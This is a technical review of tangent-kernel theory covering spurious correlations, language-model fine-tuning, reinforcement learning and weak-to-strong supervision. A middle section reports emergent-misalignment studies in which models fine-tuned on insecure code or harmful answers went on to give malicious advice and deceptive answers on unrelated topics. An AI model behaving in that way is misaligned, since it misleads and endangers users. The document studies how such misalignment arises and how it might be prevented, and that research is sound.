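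In these tasks the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks they approximated. In another set of tasks, where the label depended on a single direction in the input, the order of difficulty was again the same for both kinds of model, but the networks did far better. When the labels were based on the original classes, some networks did much better than their linearised versions, mostly with larger training sets. The initial kernel therefore predicted the order of difficulty within each set of tasks, but not which kind of model would be more accurate or by how much.

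For spurious correlations, this gives some support to using eigenvalues to judge which of two rules would be easier for a network to learn. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained on each rule separately. When two rules fit the same data, learning one can slow the learning of the other, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' parity experiments. A ranking of rules learned separately does not capture this interaction.

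They also found that the kernel became much more aligned with the function the network was learning, while its relative alignments with other functions changed far less. This made fitting faster but didn't always improve generalisation. When the task was to predict the sign of the 400th eigenfunction, a linearised model using the trained kernel fitted the training data faster than one using the initial kernel, but had much lower test accuracy.

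*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changing features from improving them more explicitly than earlier work. It defines feature quality as the tangent kernel's test error minus the network's, and compares this with feature-learning strength, one measure of which is how much the tangent kernel changes during training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much with randomly shuffled labels as with the true ones, although shuffled labels contain no rule that could generalise.

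On an artificial task with fully connected networks, the strength of feature learning at first seemed to differ between true and shuffled labels. Rescaling the output removed this difference but left the test error largely unchanged. Large kernel movement is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended rule, or any general rule.

Göring and colleagues also found that a wide residual network and its tangent kernel performed similarly on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 examples. On the artificial tasks, the network outperformed the kernel by orders of magnitude with more than about 1,000 examples. These results are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues, who used different networks and tasks. Both are reasons not to judge the kernel approximation from one dataset size. Most of this evidence comes from small images and networks far smaller than current large models.

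### When the simpler rule is the intended one

George and colleagues gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels. Both regimes learned the correctly labelled images first, but the rich run spent more of its training on them before it began to memorise the wrong labels, and it reached a lower test loss. On CelebA and Waterbirds, however, the same tendency to learn the easier pattern first increased early reliance on the cue.

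This supports the view that the direction of the effect depends on whether the intended or the spurious rule is easier to learn. The angle experiment also fits this view, since the intended rule needed only two of the four inputs. But which rule is easier can differ between the two regimes, because the kernel's eigenfunctions are easy for a linearised network to learn but can be hard for the original network.

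The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. A rule that is right a fraction p of the time needs about

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

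bits of correction per example.

Suppose a simple shortcut takes 10 bits to state and is right 80% of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,010 bits and is right 90% of the time. A complicated cue from the surroundings takes 5,010 bits and is right 99% of the time in training, but fails elsewhere. The shortcut gives the shortest description up to about 4,000 examples, the intended rule from there to about 10,300, and the complicated cue beyond that, so more data first helps and then harms generalisation. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved between features in the same order as the theory's optimal compressors.

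A preference for simple rules can therefore protect a network from a spurious cue that is more complicated than the intended rule. If feature learning strengthens that preference, it should help in such cases and hurt when the cue is simpler. This is the most plausible interpretation of the experiments, but none of them swaps which feature is intended and which is spurious while keeping everything else the same.

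Such a test would be fairly easy to build from images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on such pairs and found that the networks used only the digit, which is the simpler half. In one version of the test, the digit would determine the label and the photograph would only correlate with it. In the other, the roles would be swapped. If networks trained with several values of α were compared at equal progress on the matching pairs, stronger feature learning should raise early accuracy on conflicting pairs in the first version and lower it in the second.

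## How far the kernel picture holds for fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network, usually on a small dataset and with a low learning rate. This is the most favourable case for a fixed-feature model. A network that starts near a solution moves less, so its gradients change less than those of a network trained from scratch. The frozen features are also much better, because they come from pretraining instead of random weights. The relevant kernel is the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights w₀. If this kernel stayed fixed during fine-tuning, one could calculate beforehand which rule a language model would learn. But the theorem of Jacot and colleagues assumes random initial weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a pretrained network's kernel stays fixed.

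### Tasks that resemble pretraining

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues worked out when fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They require that each step change the output by about as much as the gradient predicts, and that the gradients stay close to their values before training. They prove that very wide networks meet both conditions if the pretrained network's error on the new task shrinks to zero as the width grows. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to this error, so the weights barely change when the network can almost solve the task already.

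A good prompt helps meet this condition. For example, one can classify film reviews by appending "It was" and a blank to each review, then comparing the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". Filling in the blank is a special case of the pretraining task, whereas classifying reviews with a new output layer is not.

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Kernel regression with the pretrained kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score on 12 tasks. On eight of them, fine-tuning also behaved like a kernel method. With 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 88.3% on a sentiment task and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On TREC, a question-classification task, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. Without prompts, the kernel scored up to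 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where it was only 3 points below with prompts.

The count of eight depends on generous thresholds that Malladi and colleagues chose by hand. The linearised network had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by an average of up to twice their size.

Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the kernel's failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt, for example, was just a colon. In three of the entailment tasks, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the prompts produced ungrammatical or unnatural text. They still find the entailment results puzzling, because the pretrained model was well above chance on two entailment tasks that the kernel couldn't solve and near chance on two that the kernel often solved. Even on a news classification task that the kernel solved, the learning rate that gave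 the best fine-tuning results was high enough to take training out of the kernel regime.

The theory also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that several later studies use. LoRA freezes each weight matrix and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices. One thin matrix starts at zero and the other at random values, so the initial gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so the kernel is almost the same as in full fine-tuning.

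### Enforcing linearity with a penalty

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, build on this account. Instead of assuming that fine-tuning is nearly linear, they add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. For squared error and very small steps, they prove that after training time t the weights have moved at most

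2LE(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Here E is the size of the pretrained model's error on the training data, and L is an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change with the weights. The penalty keeps this bound at or below 2LE/λ, whereas without it the bound grows in proportion to t.

They also bound the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearised version. With the penalty, this bound eventually grows in proportion to the training time rather than to its square. It keeps growing however large λ is, because the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty and moves away from the network, which the penalty holds back. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't cover ordinary fine-tuning without a penalty.

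The main experiments apply LoRA to RoBERTa-base on one task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and three that involve classifying the sentiment of reviews (SST-2, Yelp and IMDb). On SST-2, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34 and the output gap from 2.79 to 2.30, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. But penalties between 0.1 and 2 widened the gap, even though the weights moved less than without a penalty. A network can therefore stay closer to its pretrained weights without becoming more linear. Accuracy fell further on CoLA, from 79.7% to 74.6% at λ = 50.

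They then tried to predict performance from the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest after adding a small constant to each. They computed it before fine-tuning, from only 32 training examples. The table compares the four tasks when LoRA trains the attention keys in three layers, and gives the range over four choices of which weights to train.

| Task | Condition number, attention keys | Accuracy, attention keys | Condition numbers, all four choices | Accuracies, all four choices |
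|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.25% | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.15% to 73.44% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.60% | 451 to 6,792 | 82.68% to 83.60% |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.23% | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20% to 88.24% |
| IMDb | 10 | 89.49% | 10 to 5,899 | 89.49% to 89.56% |

Across tasks, a lower condition number went with higher accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2 on three tasks and of the small language model OPT-125M on four, although one pair was out of order for OPT-125M. Within a task, the condition number was much less useful for predicting accuracy. On Yelp, it varied by a factor of about 100 while accuracy varied by 0.04 points. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that the added constant should depend on which weights LoRA trains, but leave this to future work.

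The correlation between tasks doesn't follow from their theorem either. The theorem bounds the training error above and below using the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, which makes the upper bound close to the error of a model that always outputs zero. Increasing the largest eigenvalue reduces the lower bound, but in the experiments larger values went with higher loss. The correlation is therefore an empirical regularity across a few tasks, and it concerns ordinary accuracy. Predicting which of two rules a model will learn would require the eigenvalues of those two rules, not a single number for the whole kernel.

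### How pretraining changes the eigenvalues

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* analyses fine-tuning in the diagonal linear network, where each feature's coefficient βᵢ is a first-layer weight times an output weight. After pretraining, the network keeps its first-layer weights wᵢ, resets its output weights to a common value γ, and trains on a new task.

If γ is zero, the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning is proportional to Σ wᵢ²xᵢxᵢ′. When pretraining starts from very small weights of similar size in both layers, it leaves wᵢ² proportional to the size of the pretrained coefficient. Fine-tuning that then stays lazy minimises

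Σ βᵢ² / |βᵢ(pretrained)|

among the solutions that fit the new data. The more pretraining relied on a feature, the less it costs to use that feature again.

This can reverse the outcome of the two-feature example, in which the proxy is twice as large as the intended feature. If pretraining gave the intended feature a coefficient ten times the proxy's, the proxy's eigenvalue would be 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 times the intended feature's. The proxy's share of the fit would fall from 80% to 29%, and the output on the conflicting input would change from −0.6 to +0.43. If pretraining gave the intended feature no weight, its eigenvalue would be zero, and lazy fine-tuning could not learn it.

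The paper identifies four regimes. In the lazy regime just described, fine-tuning favours pretrained features but has no preference for using few of them. If the initial weights or γ are very large, fine-tuning is lazy and pretraining has no influence. If the first-layer weights start out much smaller than the output weights, fine-tuning has the L1 preference for few features, regardless of their role in pretraining. The fourth regime is intermediate, with some preference for few features and some for pretrained ones. The paper proves that a network can't have both preferences in full.

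The balance between the layers affects fine-tuning in this network, though not which solution it reaches in pretraining. Two pretrained networks can therefore compute the same function and still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data, and testing their behaviour before fine-tuning wouldn't reveal the difference.

The experiments testing the theory used a ResNet pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, with fifty random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it, as the theory predicts. The order of the intermediate settings was not always consistent. After fine-tuning, the representation had fewer dimensions but still overlapped strongly with the pretrained one, which fits the in-between regime. Small Transformers were also tested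 on modular addition, but no language models were tested.

### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a reward for each answer that a program confirms is correct. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this training runs mostly in the lazy regime.

Researchers took published models, inserted the trained weights into the linearised version of the starting model, and measured how much its word probabilities differed from the trained model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning also changed the internal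 features less, and the tangent kernel of a three-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

This is good evidence that these models stayed where the linear approximation is accurate. It doesn't show that the initial kernel could have predicted the trained weights, because the researchers used those weights to build the approximation. The divergence would also be small if training had barely changed the model, so it is most informative when compared with the divergence between the trained model and its starting point. The fraction of weights that training leaves unchanged is a poor substitute for this second divergence. That fraction was 69.5% for one of the supervised models, higher than for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

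The large divergences for supervised fine-tuning don't contradict the results of Malladi and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on a few dozen to a few hundred examples with one-word answers. The two supervised models here had learned to write long chains of reasoning. Whether fine-tuning is lazy evidently depends on how much the model has to change to learn the task.

Nguyen and colleagues use the hypothesis to explain why reinforcement learning improves models mainly on problems they can already solve often. In a lazy network, a task is easy to learn if its labels align with the initial kernel. They checked this with a digit classifier pretrained on a few common classes and many rare ones. The more uneven the class frequencies were, the worse the kernel aligned with the labels of the rare classes, and the longer reinforcement learning took to improve on them. For language models, a simpler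 explanation is that a model that rarely solves a problem gets few rewards to learn from, whatever its kernel.

They also trained a model on different subsets of a mathematics dataset and counted the test problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. On olympiad problems, the share was 68.8% before training, 69.9% after training on hard problems and 66.4% after training on easy ones. When they extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems it could not solve before, but forgot easier ones, and the linear approximation began to break down.

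Even if the hypothesis is right, the exact results for kernel regression don't carry over directly, because the model generates the answers it learns from. A fixed kernel would still limit which rules the model could learn quickly, including rules that earn the reward in an unintended way, but these experiments measured only correct answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning data that contain only one kind of bad behaviour fit both a narrow rule (behave badly on these requests) and a broad one (behave badly in general). When narrow fine-tuning produces broad misbehaviour, the result is called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) traces the finding to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. These models gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned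 on secure code did not.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports answers gave misaligned responses to 27% to 35% of prompts from other domains. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found such broad misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem. For models without intermediate checkpoints, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

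In a fixed-feature model, the narrow and broad rules would contribute to the fit in proportion to their eigenvalues under the pretrained kernel. Broad misbehaviour could appear late because it depends on patterns with small eigenvalues, which even a lazy network learns slowly, or because it begins when training leaves the lazy regime. Early stopping would help in either case, so we can't tell from its success which explanation is right.

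### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

The kernel picture makes a testable prediction about which training data cause the spread. To first order, a training step on one example makes another answer more likely if the gradients of their losses have a positive inner product. If fine-tuning is lazy, then even before it starts, the gradients for harmful answers should have larger inner products with the gradients for insecure code than with those for secure code.

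Reddy and colleagues tested this on 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The harmful answers were responses that the fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. To save computation, they used gradients from only the last four blocks of each model and compressed them. They report the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two kinds of code.

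| Model that supplies the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen (32 billion parameters) | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The values before fine-tuning, which test the kernel prediction, give it little support. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears only after the model has become misaligned. With this many examples, chance alone would produce deviations from 0.5 of only about 0.005, so the original Qwen model did have a weak signal in the predicted direction. A weak signal could matter, because training adds up thousands of gradients, whereas this measure compares one example with another. But the original Mistral model had a signal in the opposite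 direction and also became misaligned. Gradients from the earlier blocks might give a different result.

The values after fine-tuning can help diagnose misalignment, but they can't predict it, because the misaligned model has to be produced first. They also depend heavily on the model. When the gradients came from the fine-tuned Qwen and the answers came from Mistral, secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

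Gradients computed before fine-tuning were more useful for a less distant effect. Reddy and colleagues scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by how well their gradients aligned with those of unsafe answers. They then removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack on the models' safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Using a language model to read the examples and pick 20% to remove had almost no effect. The experiment only resembles a kernel prediction, because the gradients came from a smaller model than the three they fine-tuned.

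### Activations before fine-tuning

Activations are related to the tangent kernel, but they contain only part of the information in it. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the activation entering it and an error signal from the layers above. For a single position in the text, each matrix therefore contributes

(similarity of activations) × (similarity of error signals)

to the kernel. Two prompts with similar activations will influence each other strongly only if their error signals are similar as well.

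In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen on 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 everyday questions. A sparse linear regression on these activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were after fine-tuning.

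The regression was trained on the fine-tuned models' scores, whereas a kernel calculation would predict the change without using them, so this doesn't test a kernel prediction. It does show that a model's representation of a question before fine-tuning is related to how badly the model will answer it afterwards. Some questions may lead any model that has lost its safety training to give harmful answers. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated with those of the original pretrained model, but only weakly, at about 0.3 on average. On a standard set of 24 questions, the correlation between mean scores was not significant in any of 16 runs.

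Another of their experiments comes closer to the kernel picture. They measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, then checked whether fine-tuning shifted both sets in similar directions. For the last token of each prompt, at a middle layer, the overlap explained up to 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3% for random directions. At the final layer it explained less than 30%. A kernel would also make similar inputs change together. However, these measurements leave out the error signals, and they concern the direction of internal changes, not how harmful the answers are.

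Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data without broad misalignment, but didn't find one. With at least 200 test questions, no run was more than about five points out of 100 better than a run with higher training loss. A fixed-feature model would give this result, because with small steps the schedule only determines how quickly the model moves along a fixed path. But they tried this on only one model and one dataset, and changing the schedule could also have little effect on which solution a feature-learning network reaches.

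In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activations and removed them at every step of fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the same directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. These results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on features from pretraining. The kernel picture requires this idea, but many other accounts share it. Removing the directions from the weight gradients had no effect, so methods that look for the cause of misalignment in gradients could miss the activation directions that matter.

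### Does the pretraining data matter?

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a formula for how alignment changes during fine-tuning. The change depends on how far the training data push the model towards aligned or misaligned answers, weighted by a kernel. The derivation assumes that the relative sizes of the kernel's entries stay roughly stable, which earlier experiments support for short fine-tuning runs. Because the formula relies on this assumption, it isn't independent evidence for the kernel picture.

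If the pretrained kernel determines how misalignment spreads, changing the pretraining data should be able to change the spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this on synthetic tasks by raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15%. As a share of misalignment in the fine-tuned domain, it rose from 20% to 37%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

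*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such protection in language models. It compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on extra material about well-aligned AI. That model behaved better before the narrow fine-tuning, but all four became broadly misaligned with each of the three harmful datasets. The kernel picture is consistent with this result if the extra material changed the model's initial answers but had little effect on the eigenvalues of the narrow and broad rules. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

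## Alignment arguments that rest on fixed-feature models

Fine-tuning data can contain wrong labels because supervisors make mistakes. This becomes a central problem for alignment if AI systems outperform the people who supervise them. In 2023 Burns and colleagues proposed studying it by fine-tuning a strong pretrained model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the teacher. When the student becomes more accurate than its teacher, the result is called weak-to-strong generalisation. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student taught only by a GPT-2-level model recovered much of the performance gap between the two.

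Random-feature models can do this too, and their errors can be calculated, so they offer an explanation of which mistakes a student corrects and which it copies. Two other alignment arguments use fixed-feature models to predict which rule a network will learn.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, gave the first proof for random-feature models. In the first stage, a teacher with m random features learns from true labels and unlimited data, so its only weakness is its small width. In the second stage, a much wider student starts from zero and learns only from the teacher's outputs. If the student's kernel has eigenvalues ψᵢ and the teacher's output has a coefficient tᵢ on pattern i, the student's coefficient after training time t is

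(1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) tᵢ.

With unlimited training, the student reproduces the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. It can do better than the teacher only if training stops early, when it has learned the patterns with large eigenvalues but very little of the rest.

To see how much this can help, let the target have a mean square of 1 and the teacher a squared error of L_T. The teacher's fit is the best its features allow, so the product of its output and its error averages to zero. The teacher's output is therefore (1 − L_T) times the target, plus a remainder uncorrelated with the target, with mean square L_T(1 − L_T). For L_T = 0.1, the output is 0.9 times the target plus a remainder with mean square 0.09. Suppose the target has an eigenvalue of 1 and the remainder lies in patterns with an eigenvalue of 0.01.

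| Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 |

At time 5 the student has learned almost all of the teacher's 0.9 and very little of the remainder. Without the remainder, the error would be L_T² = 0.01. The result holds only if the target lies in patterns the student learns quickly, the teacher's mistakes lie in patterns it learns slowly, and training stops after it has learned the former but before it learns the latter.

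Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error is at least ¾L_T², whenever training stops. This constant has a geometric explanation. The student multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by a factor s between 0 and 1, and s² is never more than s. The student's function therefore lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's function. The squared distance from the target to this ball is

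(1 + L_T − √((1 + 3L_T)(1 − L_T))) / 2,

which is never less than ¾L_T². A teacher with an error of 0.1 cannot produce a student with an error below about 0.009.

### How large the improvement can be

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that a student can reach this quadratic rate. For a target whose patterns all have eigenvalue ψ, their formula for the teacher's error is

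L_T = ν / (ψ + ν), where ν solves Σ ψⱼ/(ψⱼ + ν) = m.

The number ν is roughly the smallest eigenvalue that a teacher with m features can resolve. For ReLU features, inputs on a d-dimensional sphere and a target of degree k, a teacher with dᵃ features has an error L_T of order d^(k−a) when a is greater than k. A student whose training is stopped at the right time has an error of order L_T². With 100 dimensions, a degree-two target and a million features, the teacher's error is about 0.01 and the student's is about 0.0001, ignoring constants.

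The student needs a training time of order dᵏ⁺¹, up to a logarithmic factor, to learn degree-k patterns. The teacher's mistakes are concentrated near degree a, at the edge of its capacity. If a is well above k, there is a wide window in which to stop training after the student has learned the degree-k patterns but before it learns most of the teacher's mistakes.

If the target has components of several degrees, there may be no stopping time at which the student's error is of order L_T², where L_T is the teacher's error. Suppose the target is mostly of degree two, with a small degree-four part whose variance is of order 1/d. A teacher with d³ features learns the degree-two part but misses the degree-four part, so its error is of order 1/d, and no stopping time brings the student's error below that order. If the teacher instead has d⁵ features and the degree-four part is of order d⁻⁵, the teacher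 can represent both parts, but the student copies the teacher's mistakes about the degree-two part while it is learning the degree-four part. The best student error is then of order L_T^(5/3).

These ReLU results assume that the actual errors approach formulas derived for Gaussian features. Oliveira and Paquette did not prove this, though their simulations in up to 28 dimensions agree closely with the formulas.

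A teacher can also be weak because it has fitted noise. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a teacher on n noisy labels with a ridge penalty, then train a student with its own ridge penalty on fresh inputs labelled by the teacher. They assume that the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients both decay as power laws. For example, if both models are very wide, the k-th eigenvalue could be k⁻² and the k-th squared coefficient k⁻³. If the teacher's ridge penalty then lets it fit about nᶻ patterns, the patterns it misses add an error of order n^(−2z), and the noise it fits adds an error of order n^(z−1).

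| Patterns the teacher fits | Teacher's error | Best student's error |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/3) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) |
| n | Does not shrink | n^(−2/3) |

In the last row, a thousand times as many true labels would leave the teacher's error unchanged but divide the student's by 100. In the first row, the teacher already has the best possible ridge, and no student can improve on the teacher's exponent. The student's advantage comes mostly from correcting for a badly chosen ridge, which someone with access to the true labels could have fixed in the teacher.

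The "strong" student can also be smaller than the teacher. With unlimited teacher-labelled data, it achieves a better exponent only if it has fewer features, because the small width keeps it from learning the noise. In other cases, a wider student can improve the exponent, even without label noise, by averaging out errors caused by the teacher's small random set of features. Limiting the number of teacher-labelled inputs can have the same filtering effect as a ridge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that earlier proofs gave the student more capacity, different regularisation or early stopping. It studies students in the same class as the teacher, trained to convergence without a ridge.

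### A student that learns features

Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress the teacher's variance but "cannot recover what the teacher could not represent". *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can overcome this limit when the teacher is a linear convolutional network and the student is a two-layer ReLU convolutional network that learns its features.

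Each input has three patches, two with signals that indicate the label and one with noise. A linear filter can detect the easy signals but not the hard ones, which appear with either sign, so their contributions cancel out. The teacher therefore labels an input correctly if it contains an easy signal, and does no better than chance if it contains only hard ones. Some inputs contain one easy and one hard signal. Because the teacher labels these correctly, the student can learn the hard signals from them, using separate filters for the two signs.

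In a simulation, 40% of the inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The teacher was right on 85.1% of test inputs. With 75 teacher-labelled examples, the student memorised noise and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy. With 2,000, it fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still beat the teacher. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse as it fitted the teacher's mistakes. Oh and colleagues prove the first two outcomes and the early success in the third, but not the later decline, which was observed in the simulation.

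The gains were smaller on modified handwritten digits. The student did worse than the teacher with 500 examples (84.6% against 86.1%) but better with 1,000 (88.3% against 85.9%) and 2,500 (86.6% against 85.9%).

The difference between this proof and the random-feature results may be due more to correlations in the data than to feature learning. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, patterns of different degrees are uncorrelated, so a teacher that has learned only degree two provides no information about degree four. In Oh and colleagues' data, the easy and hard signals occur together. A fixed-feature student whose kernel already represented the hard signal would also partly use that signal to fit the teacher's labels. But the same mechanism works for any feature that accompanies the teacher's correct labels, so the student could also learn to rely on an irrelevant background.

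### Teachers that follow a spurious cue

The random-feature teachers make scattered mistakes, but human supervisors may make consistent ones, such as preferring answers that sound confident. Suppose the teacher again has an error of 0.1, but the remainder of 0.09 is a single cue that varies independently of the target in the student's data and has the same eigenvalue as the target. By the formula for the student's coefficients, a fixed-feature student learns the cue and the target at the same speed. At time 5 its error is 0.100, and no stopping time brings it below the teacher's.

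Early stopping increases the cue's weight relative to the target's if the cue is easier to learn. If the cue has an eigenvalue of 4, the student at time 1 has a coefficient of 0.57 on the target and 0.29 on the cue. The cue is then half as strong as the target, compared with a third as strong in the teacher.

This agrees with *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which analyses linear regression. The student copies the teacher's error directly in the directions it learns, while the error is heavily damped in the other directions. Anything the teacher is structurally unable to represent also limits the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that supervisors should be judged by the part of their error that the student inherits. Two teachers with an error of 0.1 can produce students with errors of 0.011 and 0.100, so the accuracy of human labels is a poor guide to how well a model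 trained on them will do.

The closest result on spurious correlations comes from Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They model fine-tuning in the lazy regime, with a majority and a minority group. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's labelled data and b the share in the student's unlabelled data, and test on equal groups. If the two models represent group membership in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the errors are proportional to

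teacher: p + (½ − a)²M, student: 1 + (b − a)²M,

where p measures how complicated the teacher's representation of the groups is, and M how far apart it places them.

With p = 5, M = 100, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the teacher's error is 6 and the student's is 10, so the student does worse however many labels it gets. Lowering a to 0.05 raises the teacher's error to 25.25. A student trained on equally skewed inputs then has an error of 1, but one trained on balanced inputs has an error of 21.25, even though balanced data usually help against spurious correlations. This happens because a fitted model is most precise near the average of its own training inputs, and balanced inputs move the student's data away from the teacher's average, to where the teacher's labels are less reliable.

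Classifiers trained on frozen, pretrained image features showed the same pattern on four datasets. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, students gained most from similarly skewed inputs and less as the inputs became more balanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

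But the theorem doesn't cover a teacher that consistently follows the wrong rule. Both models can represent the true rule exactly, the teacher has enough data to estimate it without bias, and both errors vanish if the true labels contain no noise. The "spurious correlation" makes the teacher less precise on one group without making it wrong on average.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) does allow for a systematic bias, but its guarantee requires the bias to be small. If φ bounds the bias that the teacher adds to the student's gradient, μ measures how sharply the true loss curves around the correct solution and τ marks the edge of the region where this holds, the condition is

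φ ≤ μ√((1 − τ)/2).

With τ = 0.5, the bias can be at most half of μ. None of these papers proves how much bias a student inherits when its teacher's bias is large, consistent and easy to learn, which is the case that matters most for human supervision.

### The tangent kernel as a simplicity prior

In weak-to-strong theory, the intended rule is given and the question is whether a student can learn it from bad labels. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an alignment-forum post written in a 2022 research programme, considers CoinRun, where the labels are correct but two goals fit them. The post argues that the network's prior alone then determines which goal it learns. Program length is the wrong measure of the simplicity that networks are often said to prefer, because a parity function has a very short program but is hard for networks to learn.

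The post proposes the tangent kernel as a precise replacement. Kernel regression without a ridge gives the same predictions as Bayesian updating on a Gaussian prior over functions, with the kernel supplying the prior covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. For a list of inputs with kernel matrix K, the log prior probability of the labels y is, apart from a constant,

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y = −½ Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

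where vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of K. Labels that line up with large eigenvalues are probable. To predict how a network will generalise, one puts the training and test inputs in one list, fixes the training labels and compares candidate test labels.

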